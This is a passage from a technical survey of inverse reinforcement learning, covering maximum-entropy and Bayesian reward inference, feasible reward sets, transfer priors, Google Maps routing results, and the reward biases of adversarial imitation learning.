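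In the two-state world, for example, every expert with visits of (1.9, 8.1) takes, in discounted terms, 9 actions towards B and 1 towards A. A constant forecast of 90% therefore loses $-9\log 0.9 - \log 0.1 = 3.25$ against every one of them. Another forecast could do better against the slow expert, whose actions are perfectly predictable, but it would do worse against an expert who errs at random 10% of the time, since no forecast beats that expert's true probabilities. So 3.25 is the lowest loss a forecaster can guarantee.

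This is a good reason to use maximum entropy to predict behaviour in the environment where the learner counted the features, but it gives no evidence that the inferred reward is correct, because the forecast is 90% whether the gap is 2.44 or 4.88.

### The economists' reason

The case for the recovered reward is stronger if we treat the softmax formula as a true description of how the expert acts. Kang proves that the economists' model, in which the agent responds to payoffs the observer can't see, gives the same policy as maximum causal entropy IRL. If we add independent Gumbel noise with mean zero and scale $\alpha$ to each Q-value, the expected value of the largest sum is $\alpha \log \sum_a \exp(Q(s,a)/\alpha)$. This is the smoothed maximum in the soft Bellman equations, so the temperature is the scale of the hidden payoffs.

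Kang's calculation also explains the entropy bonus. When the agent chooses an action, the hidden payoff of that action averages $-\alpha \log \pi(a \mid s)$. An expert who heads towards A only 10% of the time does so when the hidden payoff is large, 2.30α on average, compared with 0.11α for the action they take the other 90% of the time. Averaged over all choices, these payoffs equal the entropy bonus. This partly answers Rawat and Rust's question of why anybody would care about entropy. An agent that cares only about payoffs still earns the bonus, because it selects actions when their hidden payoffs are high.

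*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Policy Estimates* (Sanghvi, Usami and colleagues, 2021) shows that for linear rewards, maximum causal entropy IRL and Rust's 1980s estimator follow the same gradient. Both maximise the likelihood of the expert's actions under the same model. If that model is true, and the features are rich enough to express the reward but restricted enough to identify it, the estimate approaches the true weights divided by the temperature as the data grows. Neither Jaynes's principle nor the forecasting game provides a comparable guarantee.

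The argument assumes that hidden payoffs are independent across actions and over time, which is an empirical claim that may be false. A driver's feelings about a road apply whichever side of its traffic island they pass, so the hidden payoffs of those two actions are correlated. Hidden payoffs can also be correlated over time, since a driver who is avoiding motorways today will avoid them at every junction. A later section covers what happens to the reward when such assumptions fail.

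Even if the formula fits perfectly, we can't use it to tell whether the 10% of actions towards A are mistakes or responses to hidden payoffs, because the estimated gap is 2.44α either way. If hidden payoffs explain these actions, they are good decisions, and a helper who always steered the expert to B would make things worse. If they are mistakes, the same helper would do some good.

Maximum likelihood also works for nonlinear rewards. When the reward is a neural network, there is no fixed list of features to match. Gleave and Toyer note that the original entropy justification then no longer applies, although the method seems to work well in practice. So most large applications rely on the likelihood argument, whether or not the researchers mention hidden payoffs.

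Economists have also developed ways to find the answer with less computation. Each update of the reward normally requires a new backward pass. Hotz and Miller's 1993 method estimates the expert's policy from the data and uses it to approximate future values, after which each update takes only matrix multiplications. Aguirregabiria and Mira later repeated these steps, improving the policy estimate each round. According to Sanghvi and colleagues, the repeated version converges to the exact answer if the first estimate is close enough.

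### From Pittsburgh taxis to Google Maps

Ziebart and colleagues tested their method on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, who covered over 100,000 miles in 12 weeks. They modelled the road network as deterministic, with more than 300,000 segments, so the problem with random transitions didn't arise. The reward had 22 features, such as the miles driven on each type of road and the number of left turns. They trained on a fifth of the usable trips and predicted the routes of the other 7,403 from their starting points and destinations.

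The predicted route shared at least 90% of its distance with the driver's on 53.0% of trips. The figure was 50.8% for the best model based on Boltzmann choice, 46.6% for maximum margin planning and 43.1% for simply choosing the fastest route. These gains are modest but statistically significant. Because the reward was the same for every destination, they also show some transfer to new destinations on a familiar map. Ziebart and colleagues converted the weights into seconds by fixing the speed of interstate driving at 65 miles per hour, but they had no independent measure of drivers' preferences to compare them with.

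*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) applies the same ideas to a road network with 200 million states, using 110 million trips and a reward with 360 million parameters. Route quality is the share of trips for which the recommended route exactly matches the one the traveller took. For driving worldwide, this share rose from 42.8% with Google's hand-tuned costs to 49.6%, a relative gain of about 16%. For mopeds and other two-wheelers, the relative gain was about 24%. Rawat and Rust quote both figures as improvements in global route quality, but the two-wheeler data covered only the trial cities.

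The driving results for the nine trial cities separate the effect of the selection rule from that of the reward class. The table gives the percentage of exact matches, which was 42.7% for the hand-tuned costs.

| Method | Weights on road features | A weight for every link | Neural network plus a weight for every link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum margin | 42.4 | 48.5 | 46.8 |
| Boltzmann choice | 45.2 | 49.0 | 49.9 |
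| Maximum entropy | 45.2 | 49.2 | 50.1 |
| Google's combination | 45.5 | 49.3 | 50.3 |

Giving each link its own weight adds roughly four to six points to every method in the table, while replacing Boltzmann choice with maximum entropy changes the result by at most about 0.2 points. Google's combined method follows a soft-optimal policy for the first ten steps and the single best route after that. It would reduce to maximum margin planning with no soft steps, to Boltzmann choice with one, and to maximum entropy with unlimited soft steps. It trains 70% faster than pure maximum entropy, but its lead in accuracy is tiny, and the team counted differences as significant at p-values below 0.122, a looser threshold than the usual 0.05.

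An exact match measures imitation, and some of the learned weights clearly aren't preferences. In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked a good route as private because of a gate that is never closed. The model compensated by learning a large positive reward for the gated stretch. This helps navigation, but it doesn't mean drivers prefer that stretch for its own sake, and if someone corrected the map, the extra reward would draw them to it for no reason. The researchers acknowledge that the system will learn some rewards that don't reflect what users want. The trips also came from people using the app's navigation, so some were presumably following Google's earlier suggestions.

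### Other ways to reward randomness

Some bonuses other than Shannon entropy also give a unique, spread-out policy. *Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Jeon, Su and colleagues, 2020) allows any strongly convex penalty on predictable behaviour. Rewarding the Tsallis entropy $\tfrac{1}{2}(1 - \sum_a p_a^2)$, for example, lets the agent give bad actions a probability of exactly zero.

In the two-state world with a Tsallis bonus of weight $\lambda$, the difference between the action probabilities equals $0.9(y-x)/\lambda$, capped at 1. The gap $y-x$ for the 90% expert is then $0.89\lambda$ instead of $2.44\alpha$. Explaining a perfectly consistent expert no longer requires an infinite reward, because any gap of at least $1.11\lambda$ is enough.

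The two bonuses differ in their predictions as well as their scale. If the discount fell from 0.9 to 0.5, the 90% expert would take the B-ward action 77% of the time under the ordinary entropy model and 72% of the time under the Tsallis model. The original data can't distinguish the two models, but data from the second discount could.

For each bonus, Jeon and colleagues derive a reward that can be computed directly from the expert's policy. For ordinary entropy, this is the log-policy reward, and the rewards for the other bonuses likewise restate the policy. Jeon and colleagues also show that shaping leaves the policy unchanged under any of these bonuses.

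### A guarantee for the training loop

Solving the whole planning problem after every change of reward is slow, so many recent methods alternate one round of policy improvement with one small step on the reward. *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* (Chen, Zou and colleagues, 2025) shows that several of these "non-adversarial" methods all maximise the likelihood of the expert's actions. Earlier work had proved that such training converges if the step size shrinks over time, and that it reaches the highest likelihood when rewards are linear, but a single step could still lower the likelihood.

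Chen and colleagues look for steps that can't. Let $\ell(r)$ be the log-likelihood of the expert's actions under the soft-optimal policy for reward $r$. Let $\ell_r(r')$ be the approximation that changes the reward to $r'$ but keeps the old policy. They prove that

$$\ell(r') \;\ge\; \ell_r(r') - C \max_{s,a} |r'(s,a) - r(s,a)|$$

The two sides are equal when $r' = r$, so a learner that picks $r'$ to maximise the right-hand side never lowers the likelihood, provided it finds the exact soft-optimal policy each time.

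The constant $C$ is so large that the learner never changes the reward. $C$ is always more than $2|A|/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is 400 in the two-state world. Expert and learner each make 10 discounted visits in total, so if the largest change to any payoff is $\varepsilon$, the approximation can improve by at most $20\varepsilon$, while the penalty is more than $400\varepsilon$. The likelihood doesn't fall, but only because the reward stays the same. The penalty exceeds the improvement for any discount and any number of actions.

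Chen and colleagues say that $C$ is often too large, which makes the steps too small, and that the procedure can get stuck. Their practical algorithm replaces $C$ with a coefficient that adjusts during training, and it only approximates the best policy, so the guarantee doesn't cover it. In experiments on nine simulated robot tasks, it had the highest average return of the learned methods on eight, but it stayed well below the expert on the hardest tasks. They also trained a policy on the recovered reward in a simulated moon landing with wind that was absent during learning, and the lander usually coped.

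## Choosing with a prior, or keeping the whole set of rewards

Margin and entropy methods return one reward and discard the rest of the feasible set. Ramachandran and Amir's Bayesian method assigns a probability to every candidate reward. Later theoretical work estimates the feasible set itself, without assigning probabilities. Both approaches postpone choosing a reward, but an agent that has to act in a new environment needs some rule for choosing one.

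### Weighing rewards by how well they explain the expert

The learner starts with a prior $P(r)$ over rewards. The likelihood is the probability of the recorded actions $D$ if the expert follows Boltzmann choice. Multiplying the two gives the posterior, up to a constant:

$$P(r \mid D) \;\propto\; P(r) \prod_{(s,a) \in D} \frac{\exp\big(Q^*_r(s,a)/\alpha\big)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\big(Q^*_r(s,a')/\alpha\big)}$$

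Here $Q^*_r$ are the optimal Q-values under the candidate reward $r$. Each factor concerns a single recorded action, so the method can use fragments of runs. It also tolerates mistakes by the expert. *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) lists both as advantages over many other IRL algorithms.

In the two-state world, suppose the learner has a uniform prior between −1 and 1 for both $x$ and $y$. It then watches the expert move to B and stay there for nine more steps. With $\alpha = 1$, the posterior probability that B is the better state is over 99%, and the average gap $y - x$ is 1.25. If the prior had allowed payoffs between −10 and 10, the same ten actions would have given an average gap of about 8.6. The actions are strong evidence that B is better, but the estimated size of the gap depends largely on the prior, because the likelihood barely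 changes once the gap is large.

The posterior generally has no formula, as *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes, so learners draw samples from it. Arora and Doshi describe Ramachandran and Amir's sampling method as a random walk through the space of rewards. In a standard random walk of this type, the learner proposes a small change to its current reward and computes the new Q-values. It accepts the change if the posterior rises, and otherwise with a probability equal to the ratio of the new posterior to the old. After many steps, the rewards along the walk are approximately a sample from the posterior.

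Ramachandran and Amir then average the sampled rewards. A policy's occupancy measure fixes the weight on each payoff, so the policy's average value over the candidate rewards equals its value under the average reward. An agent that plans with the average reward therefore maximizes its expected return, given its beliefs. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) shows that this also holds when the agent acts under new transitions, a new discount or added constraints.

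According to *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Choi and Kim objected in 2011 that a policy that is optimal for the average reward can contradict the expert. This can happen even in the two-state world. Suppose a learner gives 75% probability to A being better by 2 per step and 25% to B being better by 1. It then sees the expert move once from A to B. The probability that B is better rises to 63%, but A is still better by 0.12 on average, so an agent that maximises the average reward stays in A.

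Staying in A fails to copy the expert, but it is a sound choice if the aim is to lose as little reward as possible, since wrongly going to B loses 2 per step and wrongly staying loses 1. The two aims conflict because the Boltzmann likelihood leaves some probability on rewards under which the expert made a mistake. They would not conflict if the expert never erred, because the average of any feasible rewards would then be feasible too.

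Choi and Kim proposed using the most probable reward instead. According to *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018), they also suggested that maximum margin planning and maximum entropy IRL fit the same Bayesian framework. But fitting a method into this framework may require an odd prior or likelihood, as the Laplace reading of Ng and Russell's penalty showed.

The learner can also use a posterior to choose which demonstrations to request. Arora and Doshi describe an extension that measures uncertainty about the expert's action probabilities in each state and requests demonstrations where it is greatest. This is a good way to improve imitation, but it can't resolve the ambiguity from potential shaping. The measured uncertainty could fall to zero while the learner still lacked the information needed to act well in a changed environment.

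### A flat prior takes sides

When someone knows only the range of the rewards, the usual advice is to use a uniform prior, which makes every value in that range equally likely. *Sequential Anomaly Detection using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives this advice, and *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses a uniform prior. Lazzati and Metelli prove that such a prior, though uniform over rewards, can strongly favour some behaviours over others.

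The two-state world has four deterministic policies. Under the flat prior, where $x$ and $y$ are independent and uniform, going to B and staying there is optimal with probability one half, because B is better half the time. Going to A and staying there is optimal the other half. Staying in the starting state and switching at every step each have probability zero, because they are optimal only if $x = y$ exactly.

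This may not be a fault. An optimal agent that cares only about which state it is in has no reason to keep switching unless it is indifferent, so any prior that spreads its probability smoothly over state payoffs gives the switching policy zero weight. That zero comes from the reward class, and a designer who believes in the class should presumably accept it.

Lazzati and Metelli's main example lets payoffs depend on the action as well. An agent starts in a room where one action keeps it there and the other takes it to a second room. It can never leave the second room, where it has two actions with separate payoffs. If the agent is very patient, it should stay in the first room only if the payoff for staying is higher than both payoffs in the second. Under a flat prior, the probability of this is one third, although half of the four deterministic policies stay in the first room. The flat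 prior therefore implies that agents tend to go where they have more options.

Flat priors also favour some noisy experts over others. For example, a soft-optimal expert with $\alpha = 1$ might choose between two actions in a single state, with payoffs between −1 and 1. If the expert picks each action half the time, the payoffs must be equal. If the expert picks one action two thirds of the time, they must differ by $\log 2$, or 0.69. Fewer pairs of payoffs in the allowed range have that difference, so the prior gives about 50% more weight to the expert who picks both actions equally often.

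For optimal experts, the bias disappears on average if the transitions are drawn uniformly at random, because every world that favours one policy over another has an equally likely counterpart in which the actions' effects are swapped. The averaging doesn't help a learner who faces one particular world, and Lazzati and Metelli show that for noisy experts the bias can survive it.

### Keeping every reward that fits

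A learner that distrusts all priors could report the whole feasible set and leave the choice to whoever uses the reward. Ng and Russell's inequality already defined this set implicitly. *Offline Inverse RL* (2024) credits a 2021 paper by Metelli and others with defining it explicitly and proving the first upper bound on the samples needed to estimate it. For an optimal expert, every reward in the set has the form

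$$r(s,a) = V(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s') - c(s,a)$$

where $V$ is any function of the state. The penalty $c(s,a)$ is zero for actions the expert takes and any non-negative number for the others. So the set contains every reward that one can make by discouraging the actions the expert avoided and then applying potential shaping. The true reward of 0 in A and 1 in B, for instance, comes from values of 9 and 10 and a penalty of 0.9 on each action the expert avoids.

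Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask how much data it takes to estimate this set when the agent acts for $T$ steps and payoffs lie between −1 and 1. They count two sets as $\varepsilon$-close if every reward in either one has a reward in the other that differs from it by at most $\varepsilon$ in any entry. The learner may pick any state and action, see one random next state, and see what the expert would do there. To be $\varepsilon$-close with probability $1 - \delta$, it needs a number of samples of order

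$$\frac{T^3\, |S|\,|A|}{\varepsilon^2}\Big(|S| + \log\frac{1}{\delta}\Big)$$

They prove this as a lower bound for the hardest worlds, and they prove that sampling every state, action and step equally often matches it up to logarithmic factors. No other sampling plan can therefore do much better in the worst case. For 100 states, five actions, 20 steps, an accuracy of 0.1 and a 1% chance of failure, their explicit lower bound is about 8.7 million samples.

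The bound grows with the square of the number of states because the set contains rewards that are sensitive to every detail of the transitions, and the learner must get all of them right. The 2021 bound grew only in proportion to the number of states, but it measured the error against a fixed pair of rewards rather than the worst pair. The expert's side of the problem is easier because the learner only needs to know whether an optimal expert ever takes an action, not how often.

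The result holds when the reward can be any function of the state, action and time step. Restricting the reward can make the estimate unstable. Suppose the expert's action leads to a good outcome 51% of the time and a bad one otherwise, while the alternative leads to each outcome half the time. A learner that estimates the 51% as 49% and assumes that the reward depends only on the state has to conclude that the expert prefers the bad outcome. If the reward may also depend on the action, a bonus of 0.02 for the expert's action is enough to offset the error.

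Metelli and colleagues show that requiring the same reward at every step, or a fixed margin, causes similar jumps. A required margin can also leave the estimated set empty. So a state-only reward, which earlier looked like a remedy for ambiguity, makes the estimated set more sensitive to errors in the transitions.

The bounds give the amount of data needed to estimate the set of rewards consistent with the expert's behaviour. They don't make the set smaller, and it still contains the zero reward. If the estimate is good, then for any reward the expert might have, the estimated set contains one that leads to nearly optimal behaviour under it, but the learner can't tell which one. Metelli and colleagues leave open how their guarantee relates to a single reward chosen by, say, maximum margin or maximum entropy.

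### Scoring rewards instead of listing them

This approach fails when there are very many states, even if a few known features describe both the transitions and the rewards. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025) prove this in *Reward Compatibility* with a one-step problem. An agent starts in one of many states and picks action 1 or 2. Action 1 gives the same reward $\theta$ in every state, and action 2 always gives a reward of zero.

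If the expert picks action 1 in every state, $\theta$ can be any number from 0 to 1. If it picks action 2 in even one state, only $\theta = 0$ makes its choices optimal. With a million states, a learner that has checked all but one and found only action 1 still can't determine whether the feasible set is the whole interval or a single point.

But one lapse in a million states is a poor reason to reject $\theta = 1$. Lazzati and colleagues therefore replace the yes-or-no test with a score, which *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (2024) presented in an earlier version. The score is the amount by which the expert falls short of the best possible total under the candidate reward:

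$$\bar{C}(r) = \max_\pi J^\pi(r) - J^{\pi_E}(r)$$

Here $J$ is the expected total reward, and a lower score means a more compatible reward. In the one-step problem with $\theta = 1$ and all million states equally likely, the lapse reduces the expert's $J$ by $10^{-6}$. In the other example, a person chooses a muffin over cake and soup. A reward of 0.99 for the muffin and 1 for the cake scores 0.01, while a reward of 0 for the muffin and 1 for the cake scores 1. Neither reward is in the feasible set, although the first clearly describes the person better.

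The algorithm now estimates the score of a proposed reward and accepts or rejects that reward, rather than producing a whole set. This scales because the score is a difference between two totals, and rarely reached states add little to either. For worlds with $d$ features, the number of samples needed to learn the transitions grows with $d^2$ and does not depend on the number of states. That result requires a learner that can explore. For a learner with only a fixed set of recordings, Lazzati and colleagues have an algorithm for small finite worlds and leave larger ones to future work.

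Compatibility is a cleaner measure of fit than membership in the feasible set, but it leaves the same ambiguity. The zero reward gets the best possible score, 0, and so does every shaped version of the true reward. The score also depends on scale, because dividing a reward by 100 divides its score by 100. In the two-state world, a reward of 0.01 in A and 0 in B scores only 0.09 for the expert who goes straight to B. A designer who accepts any reward that scores below 0.1 would accept this one, but an agent that maximised it would never leave A.

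### Four ways to choose

Sooner or later someone has to pick a policy for the new environment. Lazzati and Metelli sort existing methods by how they do this.

| Group | How the learner chooses | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Best-case | Takes any one feasible reward and plans with it | Maximum entropy IRL, the most probable reward |
| Worst-case | Looks for the policy with the smallest possible loss under the least favourable feasible reward | An earlier 2025 method by Lazzati and Metelli |
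| Average-case | Minimises the average loss over the feasible set, weighted by a prior | Bayesian IRL with the average reward |
| Heuristic | Picks a feasible reward by a rule that suits the application | Ng and Russell, maximum margin planning |

The first and last groups are closely related, as Lazzati and Metelli say, because both rely on a single reward. Calling maximum entropy IRL a best-case method is fair when the reward can depend freely on the state and action, because the method then gives no reason to choose the true reward over a shaped one. It is less fair when a few features describe the reward, since the behaviour may then be consistent with only one candidate.

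The worst case is usually very bad. Suppose the expert goes straight to B, and then the two actions swap effects. If rewards can depend on the state and action and lie between −1 and 1, two policies can differ by at most 20. An agent that goes to B and stays there could lose the full 20, and one that stays in A could lose 19.8. An agent that alternates between the states has the best worst case of the three, a loss of 15.5, but this is hardly a sensible reading of what the expert wanted.

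The method also has to limit the size of the rewards, because otherwise every policy's worst case can be infinite. Lazzati and Metelli acknowledge that nobody knows what bias the choice of limit introduces and that the worst-case policy is generally hard to compute. They prefer averaging as a compromise, as long as the prior doesn't favour some policies over others.

### An average with a simple formula

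Their prior is flat over a different set of rewards, defined by limits on the values $V$ and the penalties $c$ in the formula for the feasible set rather than on the payoffs. $V$ can lie anywhere in a range centred on zero, and each penalty anywhere between zero and a fixed maximum. Every deterministic policy gets the same weight once the range of $V$ is adjusted for how the formula stretches volumes.

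The average reward follows almost at once. Because the range of $V$ is symmetric, $V$ averages to zero, and both terms that contain it vanish. Each penalty averages to half its maximum. So the expert's action gets 0 and every other action gets the same negative number, which we can rescale to 1 and 0:

$$\bar r(s,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the expert takes } a \text{ in } s \\ 0 & \text{if the expert visits } s \text{ but does not take } a \\ 1/|A| & \text{if the expert never visits } s \end{cases}$$

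For a soft-optimal expert who visits every state, the term $\alpha \log \pi(a \mid s)$ replaces the penalty. The average is then the log-policy reward, the trivial solution that only restates the expert's behaviour. For a Boltzmann expert, the average is $\log \pi(a \mid s)$ minus the log-probability of the expert's most probable action.

These rewards take little data to estimate, because the learner only has to record what the expert did and doesn't need to know the transitions. If an optimal expert visits 100 states, each run lasts at least as many steps as the world has states, and the rarest of the 100 appears in one run out of ten, then 76 runs are enough to estimate the reward exactly with 95% probability.

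Lazzati and Metelli prove that an agent that plans with the average reward in the original environment is optimal under the expert's true reward, so the method is good for imitation. The result holds even for the two noisy kinds of expert, if the learner has the right behaviour model.

The terms that vanished from the formula matter for transfer because they linked an action to where it leads. Lazzati and Metelli prove that if an optimal or Boltzmann expert has visited every state and there are no added constraints, the agent's best policy in any new environment is to repeat the expert's favourite action in each state, regardless of the transitions and the discount.

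The log-policy reward can behave a little differently, because the agent plans with it without an entropy bonus. The agent gets −0.1 for copying the expert in a state where the expert chose the same action 90% of the time, and −0.7 in a state where the expert chose evenly between two actions. It therefore has a reason to head for states where the expert was predictable, whether or not the expert preferred them.

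### Reversing the controls

Lazzati and Metelli show this copying in simulations on a 10 × 10 grid with four arrow actions and one for standing still. In the new environment, each arrow moves the agent in the opposite direction. In one simulation, the expert goes right for a few steps and then stops. They compare their agent with a mimic, the policy whose occupancy measure in the new grid comes closest to the expert's in the old one. The two behave similarly, and both largely replay the expert's arrows. The main difference is that the mimic gives more weight to states where the expert spent more time, while their agent weights all the expert's states equally. Results are similar with noisy experts.

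If the expert was walking to a café on the right, pressing the same arrows now takes the agent away from it. The comparison with a mimic can't show whether that is a mistake, because it involves no true reward to check against. Lazzati and Metelli acknowledge that Fu and colleagues discussed the log-policy reward in 2017, found that it could fail in new environments, and added assumptions to get a reward that transfers better. They reply that, without such assumptions, the log-policy reward minimises the average error.

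This holds for their prior, but other priors give different answers. The table compares three priors for the prompt expert in the two-state world, now with the two actions swapped. Each prior is averaged over the rewards that make the expert optimal. The last two columns give the total reward the agent gets if the expert really cared about being in B, and if it cared about choosing "move" in A and "stay" in B.

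| Prior | Average reward | Agent after the swap | Expert wanted B | Expert wanted those actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat over state payoffs | −0.33 in A, 0.33 in B | Goes to B and stays | 9 | 0 |
| Flat over state-action payoffs | About 0.5 for "stay" in B, −0.3 for "stay" in A, −0.1 for the rest | Alternates | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| Lazzati and Metelli's | 1 for the expert's actions, 0 for the rest | Remains in A | 0 | 10 |

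The order reverses completely between the last two columns. Each prior makes an assumption about whether the expert cared about places or actions, and the recordings aren't enough to check it. Lazzati and Metelli's prior is neutral about which policy the expert will show in the original environment. They prove that it can stop being neutral in a changed environment, where the agent has to use it.

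Lazzati and Metelli call their prior a mathematical tool and don't claim that experts' rewards follow it. This weakens the argument for averaging, because minimising an average loss is compelling only if the weights reflect somebody's beliefs. Most designers do have relevant beliefs. Someone who reverses the arrows on a controller knows that people press arrows to get somewhere, and a prior over state payoffs is a simple way to use that knowledge. Lazzati and Metelli call for broader experiments to find out where their method generalises well and where it needs more structure.

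## Reading a reward off a trained discriminator

Most of the methods so far solve a planning problem every time they change the reward, which is slow in a large environment. In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Ho and Ermon (2016) questioned the need to learn a reward when the goal is only to imitate. Their method trains a classifier, called the discriminator, to distinguish the expert's behaviour from the learner's, and trains the learner to behave in ways the discriminator mistakes for the expert's. The learner still needs a reward at each step, so someone has to choose a formula for computing it from the discriminator's output.

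### Training a policy to fool a classifier

Ho and Ermon start from maximum causal entropy IRL with a reward that can depend freely on state and action, and add a convex penalty $\psi$ on the reward. They prove that inferring a reward this way and then optimising it gives the policy that solves

$$\min_\pi \; \psi^*(d^\pi - d^E) - H(\pi)$$

Here $d^E$ is the expert's occupancy measure, and $\psi^*$ (the convex conjugate of $\psi$) measures how far the learner's occupancy is from it. With no penalty, the learner has to match the expert's occupancy exactly. This is a bad aim when there are few recordings, because the learner would have to avoid every state and action missing from them. A penalty that allows only weighted sums of features, with a weight vector of length at most 1, gives Abbeel and Ng's distance. Ho and Ermon chose a penalty that gives the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which a classifier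 can estimate.

Let $D(s,a)$ be the classifier's probability that the expert produced a given state and action. (Ho and Ermon use $D$ for the learner's probability, but most later papers use the expert's.) The classifier maximises

$$\sum_{s,a} \Big[ d^E(s,a) \log D(s,a) + d^\pi(s,a) \log\big(1 - D(s,a)\big) \Big]$$

Each state–action pair has its own term, so we can maximise the terms separately. Setting the derivative to zero gives $d^E/D = d^\pi/(1-D)$, and therefore

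$$D^*(s,a) = \frac{d^E(s,a)}{d^E(s,a) + d^\pi(s,a)}$$

Training alternates between a small step that improves the classifier and a small step that improves the policy, with $-\log(1-D)$ as the reward. The learner doesn't need a model of the transitions, but it must run its policy in the environment.

Ho and Ermon tested this method on nine simulated control tasks. On the harder ones, the learner almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance, even with the fewest recordings. On a simulated humanoid it matched the expert, while behavioural cloning never got above 60%. Cloning needed fewer recordings on one task, reaching for a target. According to *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018), Ho and Ermon's method can learn from as few as 200 recorded steps of the expert but may take up to 25 million practice steps of its own.

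### What the classifier knows at the end

The two-state world shows what the classifier's output means during training. The expert goes straight to B and stays there, while the learner still acts at random. The table gives the ideal classifier's output and the reward under three common formulas. The third formula is the sum of the other two.

| State and action | Expert's occupancy | Learner's occupancy | $D$ | $-\log(1-D)$ | $\log D$ | Sum |
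|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, stay | 0 | 2.75 | 0 | 0 | $-\infty$ | $-\infty$ |
| A, move | 1 | 2.75 | 0.27 | 0.31 | −1.32 | −1.01 |
| B, stay | 9 | 2.25 | 0.80 | 1.61 | −0.22 | 1.39 |
| B, move | 0 | 2.25 | 0 | 0 | $-\infty$ | $-\infty$ |

Under the sum, moving from A to B gets a negative reward, even though the expert made the same move. The expert made it once, but the learner makes it more often because it keeps returning to A. These rewards correct the learner's current faults, much like the opponent's weights in Syed and Schapire's game, and they change as the learner improves.

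When the learner's occupancy equals the expert's, $D$ is one half for every pair they visit. The three formulas then give constant rewards of 0.69, −0.69 and 0 on those pairs, and a constant reward gives no information about what the expert wanted. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, conclude that this discriminator is unsuitable as a reward. For pairs that neither visits, the ideal $D$ is undefined (0/0), so the output depends on how the network generalises.

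This is exact only without an entropy bonus. With a bonus of weight $\lambda$, the learner's policy doesn't quite match the expert's, and it is soft-optimal at temperature $\lambda$ for the reward $-\log(1-D)$. But Ho and Ermon used a weight of 0.001 on one task and zero on the others. At such weights, the differences in reward would probably be smaller than the classifier's errors.

Stopping training before the end point doesn't solve the problem. Rawat and Rust point out that $D$ depends on occupancy measures, and therefore on the transitions, so a reward taken from it reflects the training environment as well as the expert.

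### Rewards for staying alive

All three formulas increase with $D$, so they encourage the learner to do what the expert does. But $-\log(1-D)$ is never negative, $\log D$ is never positive, and their sum can be either. The sign matters when an episode can end, because most implementations give zero reward after the end.

Suppose an expert finishes a task in 10 steps and the discount is 0.99. A learner that copies the expert perfectly has $D = 0.5$ at each step, and under the first formula it earns

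$$0.693 \times \frac{1 - 0.99^{10}}{1 - 0.99} \approx 6.6$$

A learner that loops forever collects $-100\log(1-D)$, which is more than 6.6 whenever $D$ in the loop is above about 0.064. So looping can give a higher return even when the classifier assigns the loop less than a 10% probability of coming from the expert.

The second formula, $\log D$, has the opposite fault of favoring short episodes. If the expert is a robot that walks forever, copying it perfectly earns a return of −69.3, while falling over at the first step earns $\log D$ once. Falling over is therefore better unless $D$ is below $2^{-100}$ at that step. The sum of the two formulas gives zero for a perfect copy, but early in training the classifier can easily distinguish the learner from the expert, so most rewards are negative. At $D = 0.1$, the reward is −2.2 per step, and the learner can limit its losses by ending the episode.

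The classifier lowers $D$ in the loop as the learner spends more time there. This helps, but the objective itself still favours a longer stay. When the learner matches the expert perfectly, $D = 1/2$, and one more visit to any state-action pair improves the learner's objective by adding $\log(1-D) = -0.69$ to the sum it minimises. When episodes never end, an extra visit always replaces another one and the changes cancel. Ho and Ermon's theory covers that case, in which every policy's occupancies add up to the same total. If an episode can end and the learner ignores what follows, the totals differ and matching the expert is no longer optimal.

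Kostrikov and colleagues show the problem in a world with a start, a middle state and a goal. The expert goes straight to the goal, while the learner returns from the middle to the start once before reaching it. They compute the ideal classifier for these two trajectories. With natural logarithms and a discount of 0.99, its discounted rewards sum to 1.78 for the expert's route and 2.44 for the detour.

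They also tested a reward that was not learned, fixing the classifier's output at 0.5 for every input and training a simulated one-legged hopper on the resulting constant reward of 0.69 per step. The hopper reached about a third of the expert's score and beat behavioural cloning, without seeing any demonstrations. An episode in that task ends when the robot falls, so a reward for staying upright is most of what it needs. A good score on such a task is therefore weak evidence that the classifier learned anything about the expert.

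### Giving the ending a reward

Kostrikov and colleagues' remedy is to add an absorbing state, which the agent enters when an episode ends and never leaves, and to mark it with an extra input. The classifier then learns a reward for this state, as it does for any other.

In the 10-step example, a learner that copies the expert now has $D = 0.5$ both before and after it enters the absorbing state, so it receives a reward of 0.69 at every step, for a discounted total of 69.3. A loop gives a higher total only if its $D$ is above 0.5. Every policy's occupancies again add up to 100, so Ho and Ermon's argument applies.

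This worked in experiments where a simulated robot arm had to reach a block or push one block next to another. Given 600 human demonstrations, a learner with $-\log(1-D)$ and no reward for the absorbing state failed completely, while one with the learned reward soon imitated the demonstrators.

The same paper reused old experience, which cut the amount of interaction with the environment the learner needed by a factor of about ten on average. The classifier then compares the expert with a mixture of all the learner's past policies, so its ideal output isn't one half even when the current policy matches the expert. Reweighting the old data would correct for this in principle. As a heuristic, Kostrikov and colleagues left the weights out, because they are hard to estimate and the algorithm worked well without them.

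### Comparing the formulas at scale

Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, trained over 500,000 agents on ten tasks while varying more than 50 design choices at random. They confirmed the survival bias. Without an absorbing state, $-\log(1-D)$ did much better than the other formulas on the five tasks where good behaviour makes episodes longer. This advantage disappeared when they added an absorbing state.

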